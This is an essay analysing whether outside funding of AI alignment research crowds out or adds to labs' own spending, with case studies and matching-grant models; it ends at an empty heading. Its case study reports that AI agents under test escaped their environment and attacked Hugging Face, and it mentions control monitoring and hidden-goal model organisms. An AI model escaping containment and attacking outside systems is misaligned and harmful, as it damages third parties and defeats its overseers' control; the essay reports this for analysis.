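OpenAI's wealth reaches philanthropy through the OpenAI Foundation, which planned to spend at least $1 billion across all causes in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. OpenAI says the foundation's plans for model safety include independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. But the foundation began with life sciences and jobs, writes Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads its work on AI risks, in *Resilience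 in the age of AI*. The bulletin's figure of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is a guess at one part of the foundation's budget.

Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, OpenAI will probably not go public until 2027. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of labs is coming to depend on how much those labs are worth. This concern applies more to the money funders expect than to the money they have already given.

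Outside funding's dependence on lab share prices makes crowding out harder to measure. If those prices fell sharply, donors would have less to give and labs would find it harder to raise money. Outside and lab spending might then drop together. That would look like crowding in, with less outside funding leading labs to spend less, even if neither had affected the other.

The same people can also control both outside and lab funding. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep running the company through a special class of shares, and they will also decide where their personal donations go. A founder who wants a piece of alignment research done can pay for it personally or have the company pay. Paying personally would replace lab spending more directly than anything in the lab models, because the donor also sets the lab's budget.

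Whether a cut in a lab's alignment budget counts as crowding out depends on whether the funder is treated as separate from the lab. Suppose the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic wholly owns, pays $50 million for research that the company's alignment team had planned to fund, and the team cuts its budget by the same amount. If the fund counts as an outside donor, the crowd-out rate is 1. If it counts as part of the lab, there is no outside funding and the lab's total spending is unchanged.

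The employee match raises a similar problem. When a longer-serving employee gives $1 million in shares to an alignment nonprofit, Anthropic can add $3 million. The nonprofit then receives $4 million, three-quarters of it from the lab. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the match as a non-cash expense in the company's accounts and a cost to its shareholders. In a measure of crowding out, the match counts as lab spending and the employee's gift as outside money.

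To decide whether a funder counts as outside, it is more useful to ask who controls the grants than where the money came from. Coefficient Giving would still be an outside funder if it spent the proceeds of Anthropic shares, because Anthropic could not direct the grants. A fund that a lab owns is not an outside funder. The OpenAI Foundation falls in between, since it is a separate nonprofit but one of the company's founders is in charge of its safety grants.

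However, control does not remove a grantee's financial dependence. Resolution describes its grant as a way to put rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with the labs. It expects that money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's listing may soon reach the field, and it plans to raise larger sums from several sources as it grows. Its budget could then rise and fall with the labs' share prices, even though it was founded partly to be independent of them.

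## Cases where labs use, share or pay for outside work

Unlike annual totals, individual cases can show who paid for a particular piece of work and what the lab got from it. They sometimes suggest what the lab would have done without outside help. They also show funding in both directions, from philanthropists to a lab and from labs to outsiders.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. According to *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy instead proposed a grant that OpenAI could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work.

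Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It hoped to use its board seat to work closely with a leading developer and increase the amount of research on AI risk both there and elsewhere, which would be crowding in. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage alignment research where there was promising work to do.

Because the grant was unrestricted, its crowd-out rate depends on how much of it counts as alignment funding. Suppose OpenAI spent a tenth of the $30 million on alignment and didn't change its other spending plans. Alignment spending would rise by $3 million, so the crowd-out rate would be 0.9 if the whole grant counted as alignment funding and 0 if only the $3 million did.

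Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, later reread some of the original correspondence and discussed the grant with Karnofsky. He concluded that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run low on money sooner, and would have raised its 2019 funding and created its for-profit company earlier. He thought its other early funders might also have given more. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start.

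On this account, the grant mostly replaced money that OpenAI could have found elsewhere, so it added little to OpenAI's total budget. Moskovitz has an interest in that conclusion, because critics blame the grant for speeding up OpenAI's capabilities research. But it is plausible, since Open Philanthropy noted at the time that OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue, and a developer could probably raise $30 million with much weaker results than it would need to raise $1 billion.

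Even if other funders would have given as much, they might not have sent someone to argue for alignment research. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, Karnofsky rejected the view that OpenAI had been a negative force and said there were benefits to taking part in its early decisions. Neither gave an example of a project or budget that changed as a result. Moskovitz was unsure what could legally be made public, and added that it is hard to tell what difference any one board member makes.

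Karnofsky might have had some influence on OpenAI without the grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Some of the influence he seemed to gain from the board seat could have come from talking with them at home.

OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment is weak evidence that an earlier grant to the company paid off. OpenAI made the promise six years after the grant, following the success of ChatGPT, and never gave its alignment team the full share. In a forum discussion that year, *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, one participant cited the promise as evidence that the grant had paid off. Another thought the money itself mattered much less than the people it may have attracted. By appearing to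 endorse OpenAI, the grant could have encouraged researchers worried about AI risk to work there, some on alignment and some on capabilities, though the same participant noted that most of them would have worked there anyway.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. It also had the security company CrowdStrike help review the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

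OpenAI did not pay for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR says it does not accept payment for independent assessments of this kind. It did accept free access to OpenAI's models, and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36 million the previous November, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The grant is only weak evidence that a philanthropist bought the investigation for a lab, because the Redwood researcher was working as a contractor for METR, which may have paid for that time itself. Coefficient Giving's grants did help to keep Redwood's expertise available.

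The fees that OpenAI avoided were probably small. If all three investigators worked full-time from their arrival on July 29 until they published on August 26, they each worked about 20 days. At an assumed consultancy rate of $3,000 a day for each of them, the bill would have been $180,000, less than half the list price of the free model access. Providing that access cost OpenAI less than the list price, and specialists might have charged more than $3,000 a day, so OpenAI may have saved or lost a little money overall.

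A consultancy could have done the work, but readers would have had more reason to doubt a report that OpenAI had paid for. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and that "you don't necessarily want [AI companies] regulating themselves". Berger's organisation funds Redwood, but the point about independence doesn't depend on that. If the public needs an investigator whom the lab does not pay, lab spending is a poor substitute for outside money, even if it would buy the same number of hours.

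However, the investigators were not fully independent. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR wrote that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings.

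The investigation also created work for OpenAI. METR had planned one two-day visit, but in its first two reports to the company it raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them fuller records, which its staff had to collect during what METR called an unusually busy period. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and drew partly on their findings. The outside work therefore seems to have added to OpenAI's inquiry rather than replaced it.

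OpenAI's spending on safeguards rose sharply after the incident. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold after the two-week pause. It now requires much more monitoring of its models during training and testing. It estimated that this monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

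The fees that OpenAI avoided are tiny compared with these sums. If the investigation changed a $200 million monitoring bill by 0.1%, the difference would be $200,000, more than the $180,000 in the example. An assessment of crowding out here should therefore focus on whether the investigation affected OpenAI's decisions about safeguards.

Judging by the dates, the incident itself seems to have prompted at least the earliest measures. OpenAI wrote that immediately after the incident it restricted how its research models could run, probably before the investigators arrived. It announced the larger changes on August 18, two days after the investigators' last visit but eight days before they published. Their private reports could have influenced those changes, though the investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident.

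OpenAI had another reason to act. It had early evidence that its unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, and its safety policy committed it to pausing development in that case. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A company may prefer to describe an expensive change as planned rather than forced, but OpenAI's concern about Astra would have been reason enough for some of the spending.

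Much of this spending was also not on alignment research. Isolating test systems from the internet is security work, and running monitors is a cost of operating models safely. OpenAI did extend its alignment training to more stages of development and said it was investing aggressively in alignment research, but it published no figure for either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that several senior people had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. OpenAI's safety effort in August 2026 would therefore show a rise if measured by computing power, but might show a fall if measured by senior staff.

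### The Alignment Project

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to UK AISI's Alignment Project, roughly a fifth of the fund's £27 million. Projects in the first round averaged up to about £450,000 each, so at that rate OpenAI's money would pay for about 12.

OpenAI had no say in which projects won. UK AISI had already collected proposals and had experts review them, and OpenAI's money let it fund more of those that had passed. OpenAI therefore gained no control over the research, and its competitors can use whatever the researchers publish. OpenAI may have gained some goodwill, and it did not have to find and judge projects itself.

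That saving could plausibly attract lab money to a public programme. A lab that wants to support complexity theory may employ nobody who can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Once a government institute has assessed the proposals, the lab can contribute without setting up its own programme. The timing fits this explanation, because the fund grew by about £12 million after its launch and OpenAI supplied almost half of the increase.

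One of OpenAI's stated reasons is that today's main alignment methods might not work on more advanced systems, so outsiders should also explore approaches that would still matter if those methods failed. Another is that labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of inquiry, meaning that others could do the work at least as efficiently. This could justify either new spending on theory or moving an in-house theory project to outsiders.

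OpenAI's contribution is evidence of crowding in only if the company would otherwise have spent less on alignment. The table shows three possibilities, counting the other £21.4 million in the fund as outside money.

| What OpenAI would have done without the fund | Effect of the fund on OpenAI's alignment spending | Crowd-out rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spent the £5.6m on something other than alignment | +£5.6m | −0.26 |
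| Given the £5.6m to other alignment researchers | £0 | 0 |
| Spent £8m on its own theory programme, which it now drops | −£2.4m | 0.11 |

In all three rows, the public record is that OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. The example simplifies the fund's accounts, because some of the £21.4 million came from other companies. Anthropic's share needs the same analysis as OpenAI's.

Lab money could also displace outside money. The British government might have put more into the fund if companies had not contributed, especially with approved proposals waiting for funding. In that case OpenAI's contribution would have saved taxpayers money without adding any research. OpenAI wrote that its money increased the number of projects in the current round, which makes full displacement unlikely there. But a government could still take company money into account when it sets the next budget.

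### Grants from labs to outsiders

Labs also run their own grant programmes. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for training existing models further. It wanted safety research on models with downloadable weights, like those it had just released. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics such as safeguards that survive later changes to a model, and ways to predict when a model will learn to game its training rewards.

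The company clearly benefits from this, because outsiders study risks that bear directly on its products and learn to use its service while doing so. It might therefore have offered the credits even if no philanthropist funded safety research. But researchers need salaries as well as computing power, and outside money often pays those salaries. Suppose a philanthropist pays a researcher $150,000, and the researcher then wins $50,000 in Tinker credits that the company would not otherwise have awarded. The company has then added 33 cents for each outside dollar, a crowd-out rate of −0.33.

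That figure counts the credits at their face value. If providing them costs the company only $20,000, the rate is −0.13, and if they use computing power that would otherwise be idle, the rate is close to 0. The researcher gets the same help in each case. Crowding in is therefore harder to measure when labs give credits rather than cash, because a lab can report a large contribution that costs it little.

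Credits may also save philanthropists money. Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.6 million over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, to buy computing power. At that rate, $50,000 in credits would last about three weeks. Credits on that scale can pay for a student's experiment but would not replace a philanthropist's support for a whole research group.

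OpenAI offered larger sums in December 2023, when it announced $10 million in "fast grants" for research on aligning systems more capable than humans. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, supplied part of the money, so not all of it was lab spending. The programme came from OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company dissolved five months later. A lab can increase its outside grants shortly before it cuts its own research, and a study that counted only the grants would miss the cut.

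Joint funds may make labs more willing to pay for research that helps them all. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million with money from the four companies and several philanthropists. If each company pays only when the others do, none can wait for a rival to cover the cost. This removes one cause of underspending, but a company can still take its share out of an existing safety budget.

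These programmes are also small, so changes in labs' external grants are weak evidence of how their whole alignment budgets respond to outside money. Even if all of the $10 million in fast grants had been new lab money, it would have been small beside the cost of a lab's own researchers and computing power. A lab could easily make or withdraw a gift of that size without changing its in-house plans.

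### Shared testing software and research tools

Outside money also pays for tools that labs can use for free. UK AISI released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, in May 2024. It handles tasks common to most tests, such as sending questions to a model, letting the model use tools, and scoring the results. Without it, each lab or research group would have to write and maintain similar code or adapt someone else's.

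In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool built on Inspect that has one AI system probe another for bad behaviour. The institute's work probably saved Anthropic some routine programming, and Anthropic added something new and made it public. This looks more like complementarity than substitution, but the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic would probably have built an auditing tool on its own software anyway. If so, Inspect made Petri cheaper to build, and whether it crowded out Anthropic's own alignment spending depends on whether the time its engineers saved went to more alignment work or to something else.

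A shared tool can also make results from different groups easier to compare. When an outside team publishes a test in a format that a lab already uses, the lab can run it the same day on a model that outsiders have never seen. This reduces the effort of using outside research, which is set to zero in several of the economic models. The lab might then run more tests or stop designing its own.

Tools for interpretability research have moved between labs and outsiders in both directions. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, a free library for examining what happens inside a language model, after working at Anthropic and before joining Google DeepMind. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of components that help researchers find interpretable features inside its Gemma models. Training these components takes a lot of computing power, so few outsiders could have afforded to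 make them. Because people and code move between labs and outside groups, it is difficult to say which side's spending came first.

Open software has a public development history, which researchers could use to measure crowding out. They could count how much code each lab's employees contributed to Inspect before and after UK AISI expanded its own team. If lab contributions grew as the team grew, that would suggest that outside work attracts lab work. If they shrank, labs may have been leaving maintenance to the institute. These counts would omit labs' private code, but they would measure lab effort more directly than announcements do.

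### What case histories can establish

A case history can show that a mechanism exists. METR's requests for better data led OpenAI's staff to do work they would not otherwise have done for outsiders, and UK AISI gave OpenAI vetted proposals that were ready to fund. Dates can also rule out some explanations. An investigation that began in late July could not have caused restrictions that OpenAI imposed earlier that month.

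Estimating a crowd-out rate is much harder, partly because labs publicise only some of their responses. A company will usually announce that it has joined a fund or invited investigators in, but if it cancels an interpretability project because a university has solved the problem, it has no reason to tell anyone and may not think of it as a cut. A collection of public cases will therefore include too many labs adding to outside work and too few withdrawing.

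Most of the people who know what happened have a stake in how others see it. Moskovitz was defending a grant made with his own money, Berger was describing a group that Coefficient Giving funds, and OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing incident while preparing to sell shares to the public. Their accounts may all be accurate, but a plan that the lab wrote before it knew about the outside money would be better evidence.

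Such plans may exist, since OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy for safety research funding before anyone had proposed general support, and presumably had some idea of what research it wanted to do. Comparing any early plan with the safety staff OpenAI employed in 2020 would be more informative than asking board members to recall their influence. For the Hugging Face investigation, the comparable evidence would be dated drafts of OpenAI's monitoring rules. If a requirement first appeared just after METR pointed out the relevant problem, the investigation probably contributed to it.

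Other labs could also provide a comparison, because they learned about the Hugging Face incident from the same public reports but did not have METR's investigators in their offices. If they expanded their monitoring as much as OpenAI did, news of the incident was probably enough to cause the change. If OpenAI expanded its monitoring more, the investigation might explain the difference, but OpenAI might also have done more because its own agents had carried out the attack.

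## How funders and governments try to add to lab spending

Funders can try to lower the crowd-out rate even though they can't observe it. The most common way is to pay for work that labs wouldn't otherwise do, which means predicting what labs will do. A funder can also make its money depend on what a lab contributes, and a government can require labs to do some of the work themselves.

### Forecasting what labs will study

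Delaney and colleagues made the most detailed public forecast. They collected papers from the three labs' websites and searched a preprint server for safety terms in titles, keeping papers whose first author worked at one of the labs. They sorted the 80 papers by the area that fitted each best, then asked whether work in each area would improve a lab's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. The table groups the areas by what they expected, with the number of papers in brackets.

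| Forecast in 2024 | Areas |
|---|---|
| Labs keep doing a lot | Human feedback (31), interpretability (19), robustness (10), safety evaluations (9) |
| Labs do somewhat more | Honesty (3), power-seeking (3), unlearning dangerous knowledge (2), control (0) |
| Labs do little more | Safety by design (2), model organisms of misalignment (1), multi-agent safety (0) |

"Control" means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check the code it writes. "Safety by design" means building AI systems in new ways that make them easier to prove safe.

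The research areas in the bottom row are there for different reasons. Building a deliberately deceptive model could alarm the public, encourage regulation and leave a record that the lab knew of a danger, which might be used against it in court. When several companies' systems fail together, it may be unclear who is to blame. Safety by design would mean moving away from the methods labs have used to build their products.

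An area can also include both work that labs want and work that they don't. Delaney and colleagues expected labs to favour human feedback techniques that bring benefits quickly over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. A funder who avoided all human feedback research because labs had published 31 papers on it would miss the speculative work.

Paper counts can also mislead. Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had published tests of how well AI agents cooperate. The count left out these papers for reasons such as a title without the right keywords.

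### How the forecast has fared

Nobody appears to have repeated the count with the same categories, so the forecasts can only be checked roughly. The forecast for control looks right. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that explicitly used the idea. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which organises about 800 links, treats control as one of the field's main kinds of work. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of its own models, which is a form of control, though partly because of a security incident and worries about a new model.

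The forecast for model organisms looks too pessimistic, at least for Anthropic. In 2025, its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had several teams try to identify the goal. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, noting that Anthropic pioneered the approach and might continue it against its commercial interests. But a funder who read only their summary could have concluded that no lab would pay for such work.

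Labs' incentives to study multi-agent safety have probably grown. The forecast relied partly on blame being hard to assign, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 all belonged to OpenAI. A lab that runs many of its own agents together will get the blame if they cause harm.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied a larger sample of 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six universities. They found that company research increasingly focused on work done before a system's release. That category is too broad to test the forecast, since all 11 of the earlier areas concern how developers build and test AI systems.

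### What outside funders choose

Delaney and Guest, in *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, argue that governments and philanthropists should fill the gaps. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, has done so only in part. About half of the eight topics it favoured in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, its 2025 call for technical proposals, fall in areas where the three labs had published three papers or fewer. The rest are close to robustness or interpretability, where the labs had published 29 papers. Two of the topics Open Philanthropy discouraged, new model designs and new approaches to aligning superintelligence, resemble the safety-by-design work that labs seemed unlikely to fund.

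Open Philanthropy explained its funding choices mainly by the dangers it wanted to reduce. It worried that AI agents close to human ability might develop goals that conflict with people's, and that current safety techniques would fail on systems far more capable than humans. These reasons don't depend on what labs plan to spend.

Funding an area with a higher crowd-out rate can make sense if the research there is valuable enough. Suppose a dollar of research in one area is worth three times as much as a dollar in another, but the crowd-out rate is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. An outside dollar then adds 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 units of value in the first area and 1 unit in the second. A funder who looked only for the lowest crowd-out rate would pick the second area and add less value.

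British public funders have leaned more towards work that labs seem unlikely to do. UK AISI's Alignment Project funds research in fields such as complexity theory. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, which Delaney and colleagues class as safety by design. Coefficient Giving has since moved in the same direction with its $160 million grant to Resolution.

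Coefficient Giving also looks for neglected problems. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which trainees assess projects by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Coefficient Giving has also invited people to found organisations to tackle AI safety problems "that no one owns". But a problem that nobody works on today may attract labs in two years, as AI control research did. To estimate crowding out, a funder needs to know what labs would do over the whole life of the grant.

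Some work will probably remain unattractive to labs. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI trends, as an example of work that companies often have little commercial incentive to do. But commercial interest can develop later. Coefficient Giving supported Theorem as a research nonprofit developing ways to prove that AI-written code is correct, and Theorem is now a start-up with private investment.

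The choice of method also affects which projects get money. An open call attracts proposals for work researchers already want to do, whereas a funder who searches for a founder can pick a gap in the field and look for someone to fill it. Searching takes much more staff time per dollar granted. Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls to free staff for strategy and headhunting, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

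### Paying outsiders to do what labs would do

A grant can be worthwhile even if it displaces an equal amount of lab research, if outsiders do the work better or can do something that labs can't. Suppose each outside dollar displaces *c* dollars of lab spending and is worth *v* times as much as a lab dollar. It then adds *v* − *c*, measured in lab dollars. If *c* is 1 and *v* is 1.5, each dollar granted adds 50 cents of value, although total spending stays the same. If *v* is only 0.5, each dollar granted reduces the total value by 50 cents.

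Safety tests are probably the clearest case for a high *v*. Delaney and colleagues point out that labs have a reason to design tests that their own models will pass. Paying an outside company to write the tests solves only part of the problem, because labs may prefer to hire companies that write easy ones. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggest that governments and philanthropists support such work however much labs spend on it.

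Independence also affects what researchers feel able to say. ARM Fund argues that outside researchers may be more willing to disagree with labs or point out irresponsible behaviour. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, an appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund, makes a similar case for funders independent of the labs, as AI companies gain influence over the field. Both organisations use this argument to raise money, and neither measures how often researchers at labs keep quiet. Outside researchers can also have reasons to be tactful, as METR acknowledged about its work at OpenAI.

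The argument from different methods is harder to assess. ARM Fund says that labs prefer research that suits their strengths, such as work on large models, and largely neglect interpretability on small models, alignment theory and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). Robustness is a doubtful example, because it was the third-largest area in Delaney and colleagues' count, and they suspected that labs kept much more of it secret to avoid helping attackers. Their review supports the point about interpretability, since academics can study it without access to the largest models.

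Research funded from outside the labs sometimes spreads to other institutions. Coefficient Giving says that Redwood Research pioneered methods for limiting the harm from misaligned models, and that UK AISI now works on them too. The first grant for a method may do more for the field than its size suggests, because others can see from the results that the method is worth trying. If labs then adopt the method, later grants for the same work will have a higher crowd-out rate than the first.

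Training newcomers outside labs can also be worth more than their early research if they go on to work at many organisations. A lab has less reason to pay for training that benefits its rivals.

### Research or political advocacy

If labs will pay for much of the technical work, donors might do better to fund something else. The 2026 essay on equilibrium effects recommends policy advocacy or ways to verify a treaty. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, another forum essay, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that technical research already has plenty of money, and that labs can ignore any safety method that slows them down unless the law requires them to use it.

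The essay compares more than $100 million of AI industry lobbying in 2025 with $310,000 from the largest safety group set up as a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit. These groups can lobby without limit, but their donors can't deduct gifts from taxable income. Gifts to research charities can be deducted, but those charities face strict limits on lobbying.

The essay calculates that giving $1 million to a research charity costs a donor with an income of $5 million about $659,000 after tax. It suggests giving $659,000 to a lobbying group instead. The switch is worthwhile only if each dollar given to the lobbying group does at least about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of research.

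The equilibrium essay's argument gives donors little reason to abandon long-shot theoretical research. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* takes a middle position, supporting technical work only if it is ambitious enough that it might apply to systems far more capable than humans. That rule would also exclude much of the work that labs are likely to fund themselves.

*Stop donating to AI safety research* searched for the word "policy" and found three relevant grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. A commenter named several other policy grants of over $1 million each. The author accepted the correction but replied that the recipients were still charities with limited freedom to lobby. Another commenter thought that advocacy charities were short of money too, so whether a group did research or advocacy mattered more than its tax status. *AI safety landscape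 and strategic gaps*, which presents Michael Dickens's review of 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, also found that advocacy for putting policies into practice was neglected.

At least one grantmaker thinks some advocacy is short of strong projects rather than money. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker lukeprog called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk from AI. But lukeprog thought that public argument was only a small part of the work, and that most progress, including some technical research, came from people working for years behind the scenes. For right-of-centre policy groups, lukeprog said that millions of dollars were available but strong projects were scarce. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy didn't meet many of the people who could run such projects.

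Grantmakers have described a similar shortage on the technical side. Peter Favaloro, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical grants, said a lack of staff had held that work back and excellent proposals ready to fund were surprisingly rare. If both fields lack good projects, moving money from one to the other may achieve less than either side expects.

Advocacy can also provoke a response from labs. According to the appendix to *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, companies would probably lobby more if safety groups did, but would likely have to outspend those groups by a wide margin, partly because the public distrusts technology companies. The appendix gives no evidence for the size of the safety groups' advantage. If the advantage is smaller than claimed, the effect of advocacy could shrink for much the same reason as the effect of research does.

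### Matching grants

Unlike an ordinary grant, a matching grant lowers the price a lab pays for research. If a funder adds a dollar for every dollar a lab spends, the lab pays 50 cents for each dollar of research.

In the simplest lab model, the lab gains 20√*G* from total spending of *G* million dollars, and spends $100 million when nobody else contributes. If a funder matches the lab's spending one-to-one, the total is twice the lab's own spending, *g*, so the lab maximises 20√(2*g*) − *g*. The lab then spends $200 million and the funder adds $200 million. If the funder had given that $200 million without conditions, the lab would have spent nothing.

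The result depends on how quickly further research becomes less valuable to the lab. The table compares three labs that would each spend $100 million on their own.

| What the lab wants | Lab spending with match | Outside money | Total | Total if the same outside money were unmatched | Crowd-out rate with match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 20√*G* | $200m | $200m | $400m | $200m | −0.5 |
| Gains 100 ln(*G*) | $100m | $100m | $200m | $100m | 0 |
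| A fixed programme costing $100m | $50m | $50m | $100m | $100m | 1 |

A one-for-one match halves the price a lab pays for research, so it increases the lab's own spending only if the lab then wants more than twice as much research. If the lab wants a fixed programme, the funder covers half the cost and the lab spends less of its own money.

A match can work even when contributors have to pay for it through their taxes, as in Andreoni and Bergstrom's game with subsidised gifts. If the government pays a fraction β of each contribution and charges contributor *i* a fixed share *s*ᵢ of the cost, another dollar of the public good costs that contributor

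(1 − β) + *s*ᵢβ = 1 − β(1 − *s*ᵢ)

Suppose the government pays half of each contribution and taxes two people equally to cover the bill. Giving another dollar then costs a contributor 50 cents directly and 25 cents in tax, or 75 cents in total. As long as no one pays the whole bill, the subsidy makes giving cheaper for every contributor, so a higher subsidy raises total contributions. A contributor who paid the whole bill would still pay the full dollar and have no reason to give more. Labs pay almost none of the cost of outside grants, so a match would lower their cost of giving by nearly the full amount of the match.

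Real matches usually have a limit, and a low one can remove the benefit. Suppose a funder matches the first lab in the table only up to $40 million. Once the lab has received the full match, each further dollar of research costs it a full dollar again. The lab therefore spends $60 million for a total of $100 million, as it would if the funder had given the $40 million outright. A limit of $100 million would keep lab spending at $100 million, and only a higher limit would raise it. To work, a match has to apply to the last dollar a lab spends, so a small offer to a large lab is unlikely to do much.

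Coefficient Giving has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts one to one to attract them. It also describes an implicit match, because many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. If a group accepts up to half its budget from Coefficient Giving's main donor, each dollar from another funder lets it accept one more dollar from that donor. With a limit of 40%, it can accept 67 cents more. But a group that wants independence from AI companies may not want the other funder to be a lab. The matching money might also have gone to other safety work if nobody had claimed it.

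### Quadratic matching

In 2018, Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a matching formula that rewards broad support. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If three labs each give $1 million, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1)² = $9 million, of which the matching fund supplies $6 million. If one lab gives $3 million alone, the fund adds nothing. An ordinary match would add the same amount in both cases.

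Quadratic matching can correct for labs' tendency to wait for each other. In the earlier example of two labs, which gain 20√*G* and 16√*G* from research, the first spends $100 million and the second nothing, although a total of $324 million would be best for them together. Under quadratic matching, the first lab still gives $100 million, but the second gives $64 million. The formula sets the total at (√100 + √64)², or $324 million, so the outside funder adds $160 million. Lab spending rises by $64 million, a crowd-out rate of −0.4.

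That outcome depends on a matching fund large enough to pay whatever the formula requires. The method is also easy to abuse. A company that split a $4 million contribution equally among four subsidiaries would raise the project's total funding from $4 million to $16 million. Because there are only a handful of labs, a funder could check who owned each contributor, but it would be harder to stop labs from agreeing to support projects that mainly helped them.

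### Conditions on a lab's own spending

A grant to a lab can require it to keep up its own spending, a rule known in US government grants as "maintenance of effort". An effective rule is hard to write because labs' budgets are growing. Suppose a lab spent $50 million on alignment last year and plans to spend $80 million this year. A funder gives it $20 million on condition that its own spending doesn't fall below last year's. The lab can cut its own spending from the planned $80 million to $60 million and still meet the condition. Total spending is then $80 million, the same as it would have been without the grant, so the crowd-out rate is 1.

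The funder could instead require the lab to spend the full $80 million it had planned. But the lab would have a reason to submit a low plan, or to count other work as alignment. If the requirement were a share of revenue or computing power, it would rise as the lab grew, though the funder would need access to the lab's accounts to enforce it.

Funders can set such rules in only a few grants. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider restricted grants for projects inside for-profit companies but expected them to be somewhat rare, for logistical reasons. A grant to a university can't bind a lab, because the lab isn't a party to it.

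A funder could also offer money only if a lab contributes a set amount. In the simplest lab model, suppose the funder offers $100 million if the lab also spends $100 million. If the lab refuses, it spends $100 million on research by itself and gains $200 million, for a net gain of $100 million. If it accepts, total research spending is $200 million and the lab's net gain is about $183 million. The lab should therefore accept, and the funder's money crowds out none of the lab's own spending.

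However, the lab may doubt that the funder will withhold the money, because a funder who cares about alignment will be tempted to support the research anyway. If the lab expects that, it can refuse the condition, spend nothing and still gain $200 million from the funder's $100 million of research, which is more than the $183 million it would gain by accepting. The condition works only if the funder has another good use for the money or a reputation for carrying out such threats.

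### Legal minimums

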